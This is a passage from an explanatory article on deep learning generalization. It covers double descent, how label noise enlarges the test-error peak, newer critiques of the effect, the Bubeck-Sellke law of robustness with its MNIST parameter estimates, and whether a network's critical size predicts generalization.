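The variation also explains why the improvement is slow. It shrinks roughly as N^(−1/4), and the errors it causes are proportional to its square, so they shrink roughly as N^(−1/2). Halving these extra errors takes about four times as many parameters.

Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. With 40 to 64 channels, just above the threshold of 24 to 28, single networks classified 67 to 72 per cent of new photographs correctly. Averaging 20 of them raised this to between 80.5 and 80.7 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for the widest single networks.

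According to the 2020 review by Geiger and colleagues, early stopping, small random batches and weight decay all prevent the outputs from diverging. Many ordinary training runs use at least one of these, which would make the peak harder to see.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Textbooks describe test error as a U-shaped curve that falls as a model becomes able to capture the rule and rises as the model starts to fit noise. In double descent, test error falls again beyond the point where the model fits all its training data.

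A clear example is a network whose first layer consists of fixed random features, so training adjusts only the output weights. Researchers trained this network on 10,000 digits with the square loss and, when several solutions fitted, chose the one with the smallest weights. Test error peaked at exactly 10,000 features, the smallest number that fitted the data, and the network was useless for classifying new digits at that size. With enough additional features, it became more accurate than the best network with fewer than 10,000.

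Belkin and colleagues explain the second descent by the size of the weights. A model with more features has more ways to fit the data, and some of them are smoother. For ten points on a line, a fit with 40 random ReLU features had a weight norm of about 695, adjusted for the number of features. With 4,000 features, the norm was about 159 and the curve looked smoother.

In networks that train both layers, the peak for 4,000 digits came at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden neurons. That is ten parameters per sample, far more than Spigler and colleagues needed for the compressed digits, probably mainly because the loss was different. With the square loss and ten classes, ten outputs must take exact values for each sample, which gives 40,000 equations. With the hinge loss, one output only has to clear a margin. In both experiments the peak is at the critical size for the loss used. The number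 of samples times the number of outputs is a special case of that critical size.

### How label noise moves and enlarges the peak

Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent in convolutional networks, residual networks (convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers) and transformers. They varied the label noise by giving a set share of training images a random wrong label. On CIFAR-10 without added noise, the test error of residual networks only levelled off around the threshold. With added noise, the error peaked instead, and the peak moved towards larger networks as the noise increased.

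The peak moves because wrong labels are exceptions that take extra parameters to store. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that the peak is high because a network at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit the data, so forcing it to fit a few wrong labels disrupts its answers everywhere. A larger network has many ways to fit the same labels, and training can find one that still follows the rule on other inputs.

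A peak can appear without added label noise, as it did for residual networks trained on CIFAR-100 with the original labels. However, Nakkiran and colleagues write in a summary of their work that such peaks are much smaller and easy to miss. They regard noise as a stand-in for anything the network can't easily represent. If a complicated but fixed formula produced the wrong labels, a perfect learner could predict them, but an ordinary network would have as much trouble with them as with random labels.

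More data can also increase the test error, because raising the number of training samples P raises the critical size N*. A network that was well above N* may then be right at it. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000. Longer training lowers N*, because it lets a network fit more samples. A large network can therefore start a training run below N* and end above it, and its test error can fall, rise and fall again.

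Early stopping usually removed the peak here too, with at least one exception, the residual networks on CIFAR-100 without added noise.

### What newer work has changed

Research in 2025 and 2026 has clarified the cause of the peak and cast doubt on its practical importance. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent is rarely a concern in applications. It shouldn't occur with suitable regularization, and it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size.

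For language models, another reason may be that they rarely cross the threshold. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that double descent on random sequences began exactly when the data contained more bits than the model could store, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters would reach the threshold at about 3.6 million bits, regardless of the number of samples. Most large language models train on far more data than they could memorize, so they stay on the under-parametrized side.

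One of the original examples of double descent is now in dispute. In their MNIST experiment, Belkin and colleagues started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of a smaller one, but started larger networks from random weights. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) points out that the second descent begins exactly where the procedure changes, and may be an artifact of that change. However, Belkin and colleagues also saw double descent when they used random weights at every size, though with more scatter. The 2026 paper also reports double descent on CIFAR images when networks of every size started from random weights.

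To explain the peak in test loss, *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) divides the loss into three parts. The first comes from the limits of the model class, the second from learning with finite data, and the third from relying on a single best fit instead of averaging over many plausible fits. The third part accounts for much of the peak. With 20 per cent label noise, the test loss of single networks peaked near the threshold, but the loss of an average over many sampled networks did not. This agrees with the earlier finding that averaging 20 networks removes the peak on digits. The test loss also peaked with completely random labels, where the first part is zero by construction.

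Very large networks still do better than networks at the threshold. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), accuracy on MNIST rose from 95.4 per cent at the threshold to 96.9 per cent in a network 93 times over-parametrized. On CIFAR-10 it rose from about 27.6 to 72.0 per cent.

These larger networks need not compute more complicated functions. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) found that, among networks with almost no training loss, those with lower effective dimensionality generalized better. Effective dimensionality is roughly the number of parameter directions that the data determine. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure, which estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses when it classifies new images.

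*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* notes that theorists can derive the curve and its peak rigorously for linear regression and for networks with fixed random features.

### Fitting smoothly takes more parameters

A network can fit every sample and still change its answer abruptly between them. The Lipschitz constant measures how abruptly. It is the smallest number Lip for which

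|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ Lip · ‖x − x′‖

holds for all pairs of inputs. If Lip is 2, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2. A network with a small Lipschitz constant that clears its margins is robust, because a tiny change to an image cannot change its class.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as there are samples, where d is the input dimension. For a network that fits its data to below the noise level, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

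Lip ≥ √(P·d/N)

With d = 100 and one parameter per sample, the Lipschitz constant must be at least about 10. Lowering this limit to 1 takes 100 parameters per sample.

The law requires weights that are not astronomically large, which rules out constructions that pack labels into hundreds of digits. The labels must also contain some noise, and the inputs must satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, under which smooth functions rarely stray far from their average:

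Pr(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−d·t²/(2c·Lip²))

for some constant c. Uniform points on a sphere satisfy it, and so do Gaussian points. The law also covers mixtures of such distributions, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends it to more general inputs.

The core of the proof is a counting argument:

1. Choose one function before seeing the data. If it is smooth, it is almost constant over most inputs, so it can't be near +1 on many of them and near −1 on many others. The chance that it fits P random labels is at most about exp(−P·d/Lip²).
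2. A network with N parameters can produce roughly e^N functions that differ noticeably, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.
3. One of them is likely to fit only if N is at least about P·d/Lip², which rearranges to the law.

The bound is nearly tight for random points on a sphere. A function with a smooth bump of the right sign at each sample fits any labels, has a bounded Lipschitz constant, and uses P·(d + 1) parameters.

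### The estimate for MNIST

Bubeck and Sellke apply the law to the 60,000 training images of MNIST. They replace the 784 pixels with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, since digits vary along far fewer directions than there are pixels. The table compares their estimate with the bare fitting threshold, which assumes that N* grows no faster than P from the measured range:

| Requirement for 60,000 digits | Parameters |
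|---|---|
| Fit even/odd labels from ten components | at most about 7,500 |
| One parameter per sample | 60,000 |
| Fit smoothly, effective dimension 15 | 900,000 |
| Fit smoothly, effective dimension 150 | 9 million |

Smooth fitting therefore takes more than a hundred times as many parameters as fitting alone. Part of this gap comes from compressing the images, but even with d = 10 the law gives 600,000 parameters.

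Bubeck and Sellke compare the law's estimate with earlier experiments on networks trained to classify digits correctly even after small changes to the pixels. Accuracy under such changes jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at about 3 million. These sizes are much closer to the law's estimate than to the fitting threshold.

Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured accuracy on new images, whereas the law concerns training error, and the two use different measures of distance. The noise level is also uncertain. Bubeck and Sellke treat the few per cent of digits that good models get wrong as noise. The law depends on noise, because without it a small, smooth network might simply compute the rule behind the labels.

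The law's constants are another weakness. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates the law with explicit constants. If 2 per cent of two-class labels were wrong, that version would need at least 1.8 million samples to apply. MNIST is smaller than that, so the MNIST figures are a rough scaling estimate, not a proven minimum.

### Does a low critical size predict good generalization?

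The inference works best when only the labels change. If the same kind of network, trained in the same way on the same images, needs far fewer parameters to fit true labels than random labels, it must be using a rule. Consistent with this, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that networks which gain more capacity from true labels have smaller generalization gaps.

The critical size can also fail to predict generalization when the inputs change. Fully connected networks fitted more noise images than correctly labelled real images, so their critical size was lower for noise. But nothing they learned from the noise could help them label new noise images.

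A small network that fits its training data can also have high test error. The smallest such model in Belkin and colleagues' experiments could not classify new digits at all. The lookup table that stores P labels in about √P parameters is an extreme case, because it matches the addresses of its training samples and contains no information about any others. Test error was much lower on the compressed digits, where networks at N* classified over 90 per cent of new images correctly.

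A network also doesn't need to be small to generalize well. The widest networks trained on digits and photographs were far above N* and made fewer errors than those at the threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that larger networks aren't always better. An average of several medium-sized networks can beat a much wider one, and early stopping can make a network near the threshold competitive.

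Small size does guarantee good generalization in one case, when the parameters contain far fewer bits in total than there are training samples. If each of the N parameters has b bits, the network can compute at most 2^(bN) functions. A function that misclassifies a share e of new samples has a chance of at most exp(−e·P) of fitting P independent training samples. Adding up these chances over all the functions shows that a network that fits its data almost certainly has an error rate below about 0.7·b·N/P.

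For the network with 3,900 parameters and 31,000 digits, 32-bit weights give a limit above 100 per cent, which is uninformative. If the network still fitted after rounding its weights to 3 bits, the limit would be about 26 per cent. If N* stops growing while P increases, the limit falls towards zero for any network of that size that fits the data, even one at the threshold, whereas the limit for a network at the threshold never improves if N* grows in proportion to P.
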